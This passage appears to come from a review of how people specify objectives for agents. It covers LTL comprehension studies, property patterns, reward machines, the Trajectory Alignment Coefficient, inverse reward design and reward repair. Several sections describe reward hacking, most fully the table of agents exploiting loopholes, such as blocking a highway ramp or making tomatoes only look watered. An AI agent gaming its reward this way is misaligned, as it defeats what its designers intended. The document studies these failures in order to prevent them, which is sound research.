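A reviewer should ask for traces along with the formula: at least one that the formula allows and one that it forbids. Greenman and colleagues suggest this because of an error in their reading task. Several participants described

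G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

as a light that blinks forever. A light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, and they might have noticed this if the question had asked for examples on both sides.

The choice of traces matters more than their number. The most useful allowed traces show the worst behaviour the formula permits, and the most useful forbidden traces only just break the formula. For a formula with U, the reviewer should ask about a trace in which the second condition never comes true, and about one in which the first condition continues after the second begins. For a condition without a G, a good test is a trace that meets the condition in the first state and breaks it later. It also helps to write some of these traces from the English requirement before looking at the formula, so the formula cannot influence them.

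Software can produce the examples and check them against the formula, which avoids the invalid drawings in Hurley's experiment. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which describes dangerous traffic situations in STL, used STL Debugger, a tool that generates an example satisfying a given formula. Even with backgrounds in logic, the researchers found it useful for correcting their drafts. But a generated example may be ordinary, like the first trajectory in the table. Hurley and colleagues propose generating edge cases instead, using STL's measure of how narrowly a trajectory satisfies a formula. They have not tested whether this helps reviewers.

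A reviewer can also compare several candidate formulas instead of judging one alone. Siu and colleagues recommend this as a way to avoid approval bias. A tool called PICK lets people compare candidates without reading the formulas. It finds traces that satisfy one candidate and break another, and the user decides which of these behaviours are acceptable. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, who built PICK, report that it worked significantly better than showing users the candidates, and that it helps to reveal when none of the candidates is right. In the user study in *Eventually, Understanding*, people with almost no knowledge of LTL judged a median of 8 traces to choose among three candidates, and 13 to choose among nine.

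This makes the reviewer's task similar to matching, which was the easiest task in every survey. It may be even easier than matching, because the reviewer compares a trace with what they want instead of with a formula, so a misconception about U cannot affect the comparison.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to a much larger set of candidates. In its example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, so the program presents the trace pickup, pickup, deliver, and the answer "unacceptable" eliminates that candidate. The program identified all 36 target formulas in its tests, usually with fewer than 20 traces each. But the answers came from another program that never made a mistake. A tired person might make one, and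 one wrong answer would be enough to eliminate the correct formula.

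## Choosing an easier notation, or teaching the hard one

Comparing traces catches a wrong formula after somebody has written it. To try to prevent the error, designers can replace LTL with an easier notation, or teachers can help people understand LTL better.

An easier notation could help people read specifications more accurately, write them more accurately, or produce objectives that still match their intent when an agent optimises them. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants preferred English text to formulas but were not significantly better at judging specifications with it.

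### One requirement in six notations

Suppose a robot must answer every call from a customer with a visit, at that moment or later. One visit may answer several calls.

| Notation | The requirement |
|---|---|
| LTL | G(call → F visit) |
| LTL with English keywords | always (call implies eventually visit) |
| Property pattern | call leads-to visit |
| Structured English (FRET) | Whenever call the robot shall eventually satisfy visit |
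| Declare | response(call, visit), shown as an arrow from "call" to "visit" |
| Event-processing language | Start: temporarily satisfied. On every call: temporarily violated. On every (call -> visit): temporarily satisfied |

Matthew Dwyer and colleagues proposed the property patterns, a catalogue of requirements that recur in practice. Each entry pairs a short phrase for the author to use with a ready-made translation into LTL. Entries include "a never occurs", "a occurs at most n times" and "a precedes b". A pattern covers the whole run unless the author adds a scope, such as "after s".

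FRET, a NASA requirements tool, translates sentences with fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response into temporal logic. Declare is a diagram language for business processes, in which boxes stand for activities and the lines between them for constraints. The event-processing language (EPL) is part of a program that monitors streams of events. An EPL rule has a starting truth value and a list of event patterns that change it. One such value, "temporarily violated", means that a later event can still correct the violation.

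Patterns leave less for the author to forget. The most common error in the LTL surveys was a missing "always" (G), as in call → F visit, which covers only a call in the first state. The pattern "call leads-to visit" prevents this mistake because its translation already contains both G and F. For a pharmacy robot that must dispense exactly one dose, the author can combine "dose occurs" with "dose occurs at most 1 times" without working out how to rule out an earlier dose.

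Patterns can protect experts too. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, discuss the requirement that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. They give this as a correct formula:

¬activity₂ U activity₁

But U requires its second condition to come true at some point, so the formula is false if neither activity ever happens, even though the requirement allows that case. The right operator is "weak until" (W), which the same article defines and which doesn't require the second condition to ever come true. The standard translation of the pattern "activity 1 precedes activity 2" uses W, so an author who uses the pattern cannot make this mistake.

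Patterns also save effort, because an expert can check a pattern's translation once for everyone who uses it, whereas a course in LTL helps only the people who take it. Dwyer and colleagues collected more than 500 properties from existing specifications and found that most of them fitted a pattern. Because every pattern translates into LTL, existing LTL planners and checkers don't need to change.

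Still, an easy-to-read phrase has an exact meaning that the author needs to know. "Red occurs at most 1 times" limits how often the light comes on, so a light that comes on once and stays on for three states satisfies it. This meaning works for counting doses, but not for someone who wants red to be on in only a single state. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" refers to every moment at which it is true. If a customer holds down the call button for three steps and the robot visits on the second, the robot has satisfied the "when" version, but the "whenever" version requires another visit.

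### English keywords

The smallest change to LTL's notation is to replace its letters with keywords, such as "always" for G and "eventually" for F. The US logic students in Greenman and colleagues' surveys learned LTL with keywords and still got 47% of their formulas wrong in both rounds. The keywords may have helped a little, but the surveys did not compare them with the letters.

A keyword can also carry an unwanted meaning from English, as "after" did before the course renamed it "next_state". The new name isn't used in ordinary English, so students can't apply everyday grammar to it. "Until" also misleads some people, but it has no obvious replacement because no everyday word means exactly the same as U.

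### Writing requirements with patterns

Czepa and colleagues tested whether people write requirements more accurately in patterns or EPL than in LTL. They randomly assigned 215 students at the University of Vienna, 149 from a bachelor's course and 66 from a master's course, to one of the three notations. The students received training material for their notation a week before the test and could bring it with them.

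They had 90 minutes to write five requirements on paper, taken from lending, hospital care and building work. One requirement was that once somebody has found lead in a building, a certified renovator must be present during any cleaning until the renovation ends. Three of the researchers graded each answer independently and discussed large differences. One score measured whether the answer followed the rules of the notation (syntax), and another whether it captured the requirement (meaning). The table shows the averages, which leave out eight participants whose data the researchers considered unreliable. The student rows also include the people with work experience.

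| | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meaning score** | | | |
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| At least a year's work in industry | 31% | 49% | 44% |
| **Syntax score** | | | |
| Bachelor's students | 57% | 69% | 62% |
| Master's students | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| **Minutes taken** | | | |
| Bachelor's students | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| Master's students | 52 | 56 | 59 |

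In all three groups, people who used patterns captured the meaning much better than people who used LTL. A randomly chosen bachelor's student using patterns would have a higher meaning score than one using LTL about 84% of the time. The differences in time were not significant.

They did not make people accurate enough. Pattern users averaged only about half the marks for meaning, and the best score in the whole experiment was 81%. (These marks include partial credit, so they are not comparable with the share of wrong formulas in the LTL surveys.)

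Among master's students and people with work experience, patterns and EPL did not differ significantly, but only 17 of the master's students used patterns, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. EPL is not written in plain English phrases, so plain wording is probably not the only thing that helps. Czepa and colleagues had expected EPL to do better than LTL because an EPL rule separates the starting truth value from the events that change it, while an LTL formula combines them.

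The choice of tasks may also have favored patterns. Two of the five requirements came from an article that proposes a specification language built on patterns, so they probably suited patterns well. When no pattern fits, Czepa and colleagues suggest writing the rule in EPL or adding a new pattern to the catalogue. Whoever adds a pattern has to write its LTL translation, and any mistake in it will affect everyone who uses the pattern. Czepa and colleagues propose using EPL versions to check such translations.

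The students also rated whether their answers were right. Bachelor's students were significantly more confident with patterns than with LTL, and they did do better with patterns. Among master's students, confidence was about the same in every notation. Those who used LTL agreed that their answer was correct in 46% of their ratings, although their average meaning score was 31%.

### Reading patterns and diagrams

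Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, tested reading in two experiments with 216 participants in total, again randomly assigning each person to LTL, patterns or EPL. Participants saw a finished specification, a trace and a truth value, and had to decide whether the truth value was right. For example, given the specification "call leads-to visit" and the trace "call, visit, call", "temporarily violated" would be right because no visit has yet followed the second call.

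People understood patterns best, then EPL, then LTL. The differences were statistically significant, and the second experiment reproduced them. The groups also differed significantly in speed in most comparisons, though not when writing. Novices and moderately advanced participants did not differ much.

Together, the two articles give good evidence that patterns make single requirements easier to read and write. But the reading task resembles the matching task, the easiest one in the LTL surveys. Participants judged one trace at a time, while an author or reviewer of a real system has to understand what many requirements mean together.

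Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues (2014) examined this larger task in *Understanding Declare models*. In two studies, they asked people to think aloud while working out what Declare diagrams meant. In the first study, the diagrams described four real business processes, and participants had a sheet summarising the meaning of each constraint. Most people in the two studies handled single constraints well but had considerable trouble with combinations.

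Two constraints can imply a third that the diagram does not show. Suppose a diagram for a delivery robot contains

response(pickup, delivery) and exactly(delivery, 1)

The first means that a delivery must follow every pickup, and the second that exactly one delivery takes place. The robot therefore cannot pick anything up after its delivery, because that pickup would need a second delivery. The diagram does not show this. Haisjackl and colleagues call such an effect a hidden dependency.

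Participants also had trouble with symbols that look like those in a flowchart but mean something else. An arrow in a flowchart leads to the next step, whereas Declare's response arrow means that if the first activity happens, the second must eventually follow, with any number of other activities in between. In the first study, participants read the diagrams as sequences of steps, although a Declare diagram is an unordered set of restrictions.

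Haisjackl and colleagues did not compare Declare with LTL, so we cannot conclude from their studies which is easier. But the difficulty with combinations also arises outside diagrams. "Pickup leads-to delivery" and "delivery occurs at most 1 times" imply the same hidden rule, as do the equivalent LTL formulas. So patterns' advantage for single requirements may shrink as a specification grows.

### Teaching LTL with its known misconceptions

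The other option is to keep LTL and teach it better. Prasad and colleagues built the LTL Tutor, a free website for people who have had a lecture or two on it. The site gives them multiple-choice questions in which the wrong answers match misconceptions from the earlier surveys.

To make a question, the program generates a random formula with at most four propositions and writes an English sentence for it. It then changes the formula according to fixed rules, each of which represents a misconception. One of their examples is a sentence requiring that, if the engine is ever on, the headlight must be on at that moment or later. The correct formula is G(engine → F headlight). The wrong answers could include these:

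| Wrong answer | What the learner may believe |
|---|---|
| engine → F headlight | "Always" applies even where nobody has written it |
| G(engine → headlight) | "Eventually" applies even where nobody has written it |
| F(engine → headlight) | "Always" and "eventually" refer to the same states |

Random changes to the formula would be less useful. Few learners would choose G(engine ∧ F headlight), since the sentence does not suggest an "and", and a teacher would learn little from that choice.

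When a learner chooses wrongly, the tutor explains how the chosen formula relates to the correct one and shows a trace that exposes the error. It also lets learners step through a trace and see which parts of a formula are true at each state. The tutor estimates how likely the learner is to have each misconception, giving more weight to recent mistakes. A learner who often omits G will get more formulas that contain G.

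A single wrong answer may only be a slip, so the tutor explains the most likely misconception, in general terms, only after a learner has made at least five errors. The explanation states the wrong idea ("You might think that…"), rejects it, and gives the correct rule with an example. Educators call this a refutation text, and a meta-analysis that Prasad and colleagues cite found that these texts help people learn.

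Of the 530 wrong answers that users had given by April 2025, the tutor linked 29% to a missing "always". That share may overstate how common the error is, because the tutor gives extra practice with G to people who struggle with it.

These figures show what users got wrong but don't measure what they learned. The average user answered nine questions and got two wrong. The tutor shows its general explanations, which address misconceptions directly, only after five errors, so at most 106 of the 254 users can have seen one. The data therefore contain little information about these explanations.

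In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues ask whether users improve. Their statistical model relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a person has already answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. It can detect improvement during practice, but many users work with the tutor as part of a course, and separating the tutor's effect from the course's would require a comparison group that did ordinary exercises instead. The UK students in the 2024 survey, who had practised on the earlier LTL questions, made relatively few errors, but that survey had no such comparison group either.

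One of the tutor's rules also seems not to work as intended. It is meant to catch people who think the second condition of U is optional. As published, the rule changes x U y into

(x U y) ∧ F y

The two formulas mean the same thing, so the changed one cannot serve as a wrong answer. A better choice would be x W y, which is what someone with this belief thinks x U y means.

The tutor also shows a limit of structured English. It writes its English sentences from templates inspired by Dwyer's patterns. When a formula fits no template, the tutor translates it one operator at a time, so F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues admit that such sentences are confusing. Most readers who know LTL would probably find the formula clearer.

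### When an agent optimises the specification

None of the experiments on patterns, Declare or LTL ran an agent on what the participants had written. They give evidence about reading and writing, but not about the third hope, that an easier notation leads to behaviour closer to what the author wanted. A robot that answers a call a year later satisfies the requirement in all six notations, and so does one that drives over a wet floor to get there. A notation can make a deadline or a ban easier to write down, but the author still has to think of it.

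Reward machines bring some of the structure of a temporal formula into reward design. A reward machine is a small state machine that gives out rewards as events move it from state to state. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one for delivering mail to an office. In the machine's first state, the agent gets no reward. When the agent collects the mail, the machine moves to its second state, where the agent gets a reward for delivering it.

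The machine's state serves as a memory. Without it, a reward that depends only on the agent's position would be the same whether or not the agent arrived with the mail, unless the designer added "has mail" to the description of the world. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) has a longer example, in which the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle, and gets a reward of 1 at the end. The paper calls reward machines and temporal logics "an intuitive and expressive interface" for such tasks. Only tests with users can establish that a language is intuitive, though its expressiveness can be proved mathematically.

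Booth and colleagues proposed reward machines as a remedy for the errors in their Hungry Thirsty study, but they did not test them with people, and apparently nobody has since. Reward machines may help somewhat, because an author who draws the stages of a task has to think about their order, which the participants who ranked four states did not have to do. But the author still has to choose rewards for the arrows, and P25 could have given the same points for not being thirsty in a reward machine.

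Another common error is possible in the mail example. The author has to decide what happens after a delivery. If the machine goes back to its first state, the agent earns one reward for each round trip. If the author forgets that arrow and the machine stays in its second state, the agent may earn a reward at every step it spends in the office. The best policy is then to fetch the mail once and stand in the office forever. *Reward Machines* (2020) claims only that the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. In general, they do not stop an agent from finding unintended ways to collect reward, or help a designer remember to penalize side effects.

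Even a correct formula can lose part of its meaning when a program turns it into rewards for training. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that certain kinds of general translation from LTL to rewards cannot exist. Suppose the formula is G ¬wet and a robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping onto the wet floor at every step, forever. On the second, it has a 50% chance of slipping at the first step and is safe after that. The second route is better, because it satisfies the formula half the time, while the first is certain to break it eventually. But if the first slip gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, the expected return is about −0.01 for the first route and −0.5 for the second, so an agent trained on this reward takes the first. Raising γ to 0.99999 corrects the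 order here, but a smaller chance of slipping would reverse it again. Alur and colleagues also proved that, for safety requirements like this one, no learning algorithm can have the standard guarantee that it will very probably choose almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. In the example, no fixed amount of experience is enough to distinguish a route with no risk, which is the best possible choice, from one with a tiny constant risk, which is the worst.

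To test whether a notation leads to more faithful objectives, researchers would have to ask people to write the same task in two notations, train an agent on each version, and ask the writers which agent does what they meant. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) covers the last two steps. Its participants read a description of the desired behaviour, such as avoiding danger zones while delivering an object, and then watched videos of agents trained with two kinds of reward, one with a hierarchy of tasks and one without. But language models had written all the rewards, so the study compares two reward structures, not how well people can write them. The researchers showed only agents that had completed the task, which helped viewers focus on how the agents behaved along the way but left out any reward that had made an agent fail.

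## Checking a reward against people's judgements of behaviour

People who write poor rewards can often still say which of two behaviours is better. The crash-versus-parked test relies on one such comparison, made by hand. Other methods use judgements of behaviour more systematically to score a written reward, work out what its author meant, or correct it. All these methods depend on which behaviours people see and whether they judge them correctly.

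### Scoring a reward by its agreement with a person

In 2025, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well a reward function agrees with a person about which behaviours are better. The person compares trajectories in pairs. For each pair, a program checks which trajectory has the higher return under the written reward and its discount factor. The coefficient is

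$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is Kendall's τ, the statistic used for the Hungry Thirsty rankings, with an adjustment for ties.

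The paper's example reuses Knox's driving reward and the risky policy that crashes on one drive in ten. The reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, so the risky policy has an expected return of 4. But a sensible person would rather leave the car parked than use this policy.

| Pair | Better for the person | Higher return |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving, staying parked | arriving | arriving |
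| Arriving, risky policy | arriving | arriving |
| Arriving, crashing | arriving | arriving |
| Staying parked, risky policy | **staying parked** | **risky policy** |
| Staying parked, crashing | staying parked | staying parked |
| Risky policy, crashing | risky policy | risky policy |

With five agreements and one disagreement, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If the designer lowers the reward for crashing to −90, the risky policy ties with staying parked and the coefficient rises to 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −100 it reaches 1.

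A coefficient of 1 shows only that the reward agrees with the pairs that somebody compared. With a reward of −100 for a crash, a car that crashes on one drive in twelve still has a higher expected return than a parked one, but that car was not among the policies compared. A wrong comparison can also make the better reward look worse. If the person had mistakenly ranked the risky policy above staying parked, the original reward would have scored 1 and the safer reward 0.67.

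For tasks that never end, the paper proves that the coefficient stays the same if a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, adds the same amount to each, or adds potential-based hints. With hints, this holds only if both trajectories in a pair start from the same state. These changes can make a reward much easier or harder to learn from. The coefficient can therefore detect a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly, but not one that ranks them correctly and is too hard to learn from.

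### Choosing between two rewards

The same paper tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Most of these functions were taken or adapted from those that Booth and colleagues' participants had written. An expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, showed them what the agent should do. Each person worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with each reward's coefficient as well, and with an additional chart comparing the two rankings.

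| | Rewards alone | With the coefficient | With the coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. People also took almost twice as long with the rewards alone, but that difference was not significant, and the times don't include ranking the trajectories.

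The test favoured the coefficient. It used the task metric both as an error-free "expert" and as the standard for which reward was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained with one reward were fed for only one or two steps in a run of 200, while agents trained with the other were fed for 30 to 52. Designers comparing two plausible rewards would usually face a closer choice.

All 12 trajectories also came from a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. Many of the rewards in the earlier study were valid only in such easy layouts, so a high coefficient here is weak evidence of how a reward would perform in the opposite-corner layouts. The researchers fixed the layout and the starting square so that potential-based hints would not affect the scores.

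Within that layout, a few trajectories gave a fair estimate. The researchers scored 54 rewards with small random samples and again with 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for samples of 25. The researchers had mixed poor, middling and good trajectories by using agents at different stages of training. Twelve trajectories from similar agents would probably have been less informative.

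### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a harder task. Eleven people with a master's degree or a doctorate tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs.

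After every change to the weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in each pair, so they could check whether the expert's choice had the higher return. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and counted how often the craft touched the landing pad in 125 test flights.

| Coefficient of the final reward | Participant saw it while tuning | Flights that reached the pad |
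|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |

On average, the rewards of people who saw the coefficient brought the craft to the pad on 63% of flights, compared with 20% for people who did not see it. Those who saw it also reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1 out of 7). Both differences were significant, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the 20% comes entirely from one successful participant out of five.

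The table also shows that the coefficient predicts success only loosely. With a reward that scored 0.68, the craft never reached the pad. If there are no ties, that score means the reward ranked 84% of pairs the same way as the expert. With another reward, which matched the expert on 81% of pairs, the craft succeeded every time. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, but a single bad behaviour with a high return can ruin a policy, and that behaviour may not appear in any of the clips.

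The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, which makes it hard to learn from. It is also unfaithful, because a safe landing away from the pad earns the same 1,000 points.

### Learning the weights, and coping with wrong comparisons

Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, against 50 times for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program find the weights. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise because it jumps whenever a pair changes order, so they used a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

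$$\text{average over pairs of}\quad y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh turns the difference in returns into a number between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep the function is. The craft reached the pad on 70% of flights with the program's rewards, which were trained on the expert's 148 comparisons. It reached the pad on 50% with the standard way of learning from comparisons, but the difference was not significant. With the reward that comes with Lunar Lander, it reached the pad on 100%.

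Soft-TAC differs from the standard method mainly in how it treats comparisons that contradict the current reward. Under the standard method, the more strongly a comparison contradicts the reward, the more it changes the weights, but under Soft-TAC a comparison has little effect once the contradiction is large. In a toy problem with five comparisons, one of them wrong, the wrong one undid most of what the standard method had learned from the other four, while Soft-TAC kept moving the weight in the right direction.

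Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for a very large α, wrong comparisons do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC if some available reward fits all the correct comparisons and, for every pair, a wrong answer is less likely than a right one. The second condition can hold when an expert makes occasional slips, but not when the expert has a misconception. For example, an expert who always prefers the faster landing, and never notices that it damages the legs, will teach the program to land too fast.

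Ignoring comparisons that strongly contradict the reward can also hide errors in the reward, because the program cannot distinguish them from errors by the expert.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An older line of work draws its evidence from the written reward itself. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their approach inverse reward design. They assumed that a designer has certain training environments in mind and writes a reward that produces good behaviour there. The numbers may mean nothing in other places. The central formula gives the probability that a designer who wants the true reward r\* writes the reward r̃ for the training environment M:

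$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*,M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[G_{r^*}(\tau)]\big)$$

Here τ is a trajectory of an agent that follows the written reward r̃ in M, and G with the subscript r\* is its return under the true reward. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. A program then reasons backwards from the written reward:

1. It takes one candidate for the true reward.
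2. It works out how an agent would behave in training under the written reward, and scores that behaviour with the candidate.
3. It does the same for other rewards that the designer could have written.
4. It raises the candidate's probability if the written reward did well in this comparison, and lowers it if the written reward did badly.

Suppose a training map contains only dirt and grass, and the designer writes a reward that keeps the robot on the dirt. The designer could instead have written one that sent it across the grass. One candidate for the true reward makes the grass route 2 points worse than the dirt route, and a second makes it 2 points better. With β = 1, the designer would write the dirt reward with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, if the first candidate is the true reward, and with probability 12% if the second is. If both candidates were equally likely at first, the first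 now has a probability of 88%.

Now suppose the robot later meets lava. Any given behaviour from training gets the same score under all candidates that differ only in their reward for lava, so the written reward does not change their relative probabilities. The program therefore learns nothing about the value of lava from the designer's formula, even if the formula gives lava 0 points.

The robot can then plan for the worst plausible case. For example, suppose each step scores −1, and the plausible rewards for stepping on lava range from −10 to +10. A direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes eight. Taken literally, the written reward gives lava 0, so the direct route scores higher (−4 against −8). In the worst case, the direct route scores −14, so the robot takes the detour.

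In gridworld tests, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robots to infer which rewards were plausible.

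Inverse reward design guards against omissions that made no difference in training, but not against a reward that already produced bad behaviour there, because the formula assumes that behaviour was roughly what the designer wanted. If the parcel robot's owner had trained it in a building with a wet floor, the program would infer from the drive across the water that the owner did not mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious robot can miss good outcomes, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

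These tests used simulated designers, and the formula assumes that designers' errors follow no pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors, such as the Hungry Thirsty participants' habit of ranking states, to future work.

### One reward for each environment

When a designer tunes one reward for several environments, a change that improves behaviour in one often worsens it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment instead. Their program treats each reward as evidence in the way just described, multiplies the resulting probabilities, and plans with the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards.

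The separate rewards do not have to agree. In a room with a vase and no people, the designer can choose any penalty for coming close to a person, since it has no effect on the robot's path. The program ignores that number and infers the penalty from rooms with people.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with online workers, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty people designed rewards for moving around a gridworld, and 60 for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone designed both a separate reward for each training environment and a single reward for all of them. On average across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51% less time and people rated it 85% easier. In new environments, the combined reward also lost 70% less of the achievable true reward than the single reward did.

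Part of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from writing separate rewards, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This improved the single rewards in the gridworld, but separate rewards were still significantly better in both studies.

Three further gridworld experiments, with 80 people each, found smaller average reductions of 26% in time and 44% in lost reward. Writing separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. The reduction in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

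Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and adjusted the sliders until the planner reproduced it. The studies therefore measured how well people can find slider settings that produce a path they have been shown. A designer who approved a bad path in one room would introduce that mistake into the combined reward. If no room contains a person, the combined reward can't be relied on to guide the robot's behaviour around people.

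### Searching for environments that expose a flaw

In 2021, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* described a program that chooses which environments to show the designer. The program keeps a set of candidates for the true reward, based on everything the designer has written so far. It samples many possible environments and estimates how much a revised reward from the designer would narrow down the candidates in each. It looks for an environment where the candidates lead to different drives, because the designer's answer would add nothing if they all led to the same one. It then shows that environment to the designer and asks for a revised reward.

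The program tends to find failures even though it does not search for them directly, because the current reward is only one of the candidates and is often wrong where the candidates disagree. Besides running tests with simulated designers, the researchers had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards for a simulated car merging into the left lane and revise them over four rounds. The environments chosen by the program led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than environments chosen at random or those with the most crowded roads.

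Counting violations is a simpler way to find bad situations and, according to the paper, is common in industry. It would have overlooked some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest edge cases, because these contained no violation by the study's seven criteria. In several of them, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which an expert recognises as bad driving even if nobody has written a rule against it.

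The search can find flaws only in environments that its simulator can generate. If the simulator has no cyclists, the search cannot show how the car behaves around them. If an expert wrongly accepts a near miss, the program also uses that judgement as evidence and becomes less likely to return to similar situations.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Methods that keep many candidate rewards have to work out the best behaviour for each candidate in each environment. A fast planner can do this for a simple car, but it becomes impractical when every answer requires training an agent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a single written reward and learn a correction g for it:

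$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

A neural network computes g, which starts at 0. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares this policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the program updates g to fit these comparisons. The reference policy can be an existing controller and need not be very good.

Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method uses two biases to choose among them. It avoids changing the reward for trajectories that the written reward already ranks correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward for the worse trajectory over raising it for the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this second bias because most known loopholes come from rewards that are too high for some behaviour. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so the method can eventually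 correct rewards that are too low as well.

They tested it on four tasks with known loopholes:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling automated cars near a highway ramp | rewards average speed instead of short journeys | blocks the ramp so that traffic on the highway stays fast |
| Setting pandemic rules | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
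| Giving insulin to a patient | puts the cost of treatment first | saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | counts tomatoes that only look watered | visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative on three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative on the highway task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a whole reward from comparisons and a similar repair method from the same year that lacked the two preferences and the comparisons with a reference policy. The repaired rewards also led to better behaviour than the reference policy's on every task.

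The comparisons include the agent's own trajectories, so a loophole appears in them as soon as the agent starts to use it. This is an advantage over a fixed collection of clips like the one for Lunar Lander. A loophole that the agent has not yet found can still remain after the repair. On the insulin task, agents eventually got worse when they trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair process had allowed.

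A program made all the comparisons in these tests. It usually chose the trajectory with the higher true return and made random errors, mostly when the returns were close. A person would have to compare whole runs, which last 5,760 steps on the insulin task, and might make systematic errors. Shorter clips would be easier to watch, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, not by the reward collected in it.

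Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the repaired reward's best policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires every comparison to be correct about which run falls further short of the best possible one.

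## Having a language model write the reward or the formula

A designer can also describe the task in English and have a language model write the reward or the formula. The model chooses the numbers and operators, but a person still supplies the description and usually the test for whether the result is good enough, and can make errors in either.

### The automated loop

For rewards, programs can run the whole cycle of trial and error that designers otherwise go through by hand. The approach goes back to Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, divides such systems into five steps:

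1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as Python functions.
2. A program checks that the code runs. Some systems also check that a candidate gives known successes a higher return than known failures.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. The system scores the trained policies.
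5. It keeps the best candidate, or several good ones, and gives the model feedback for the next round.

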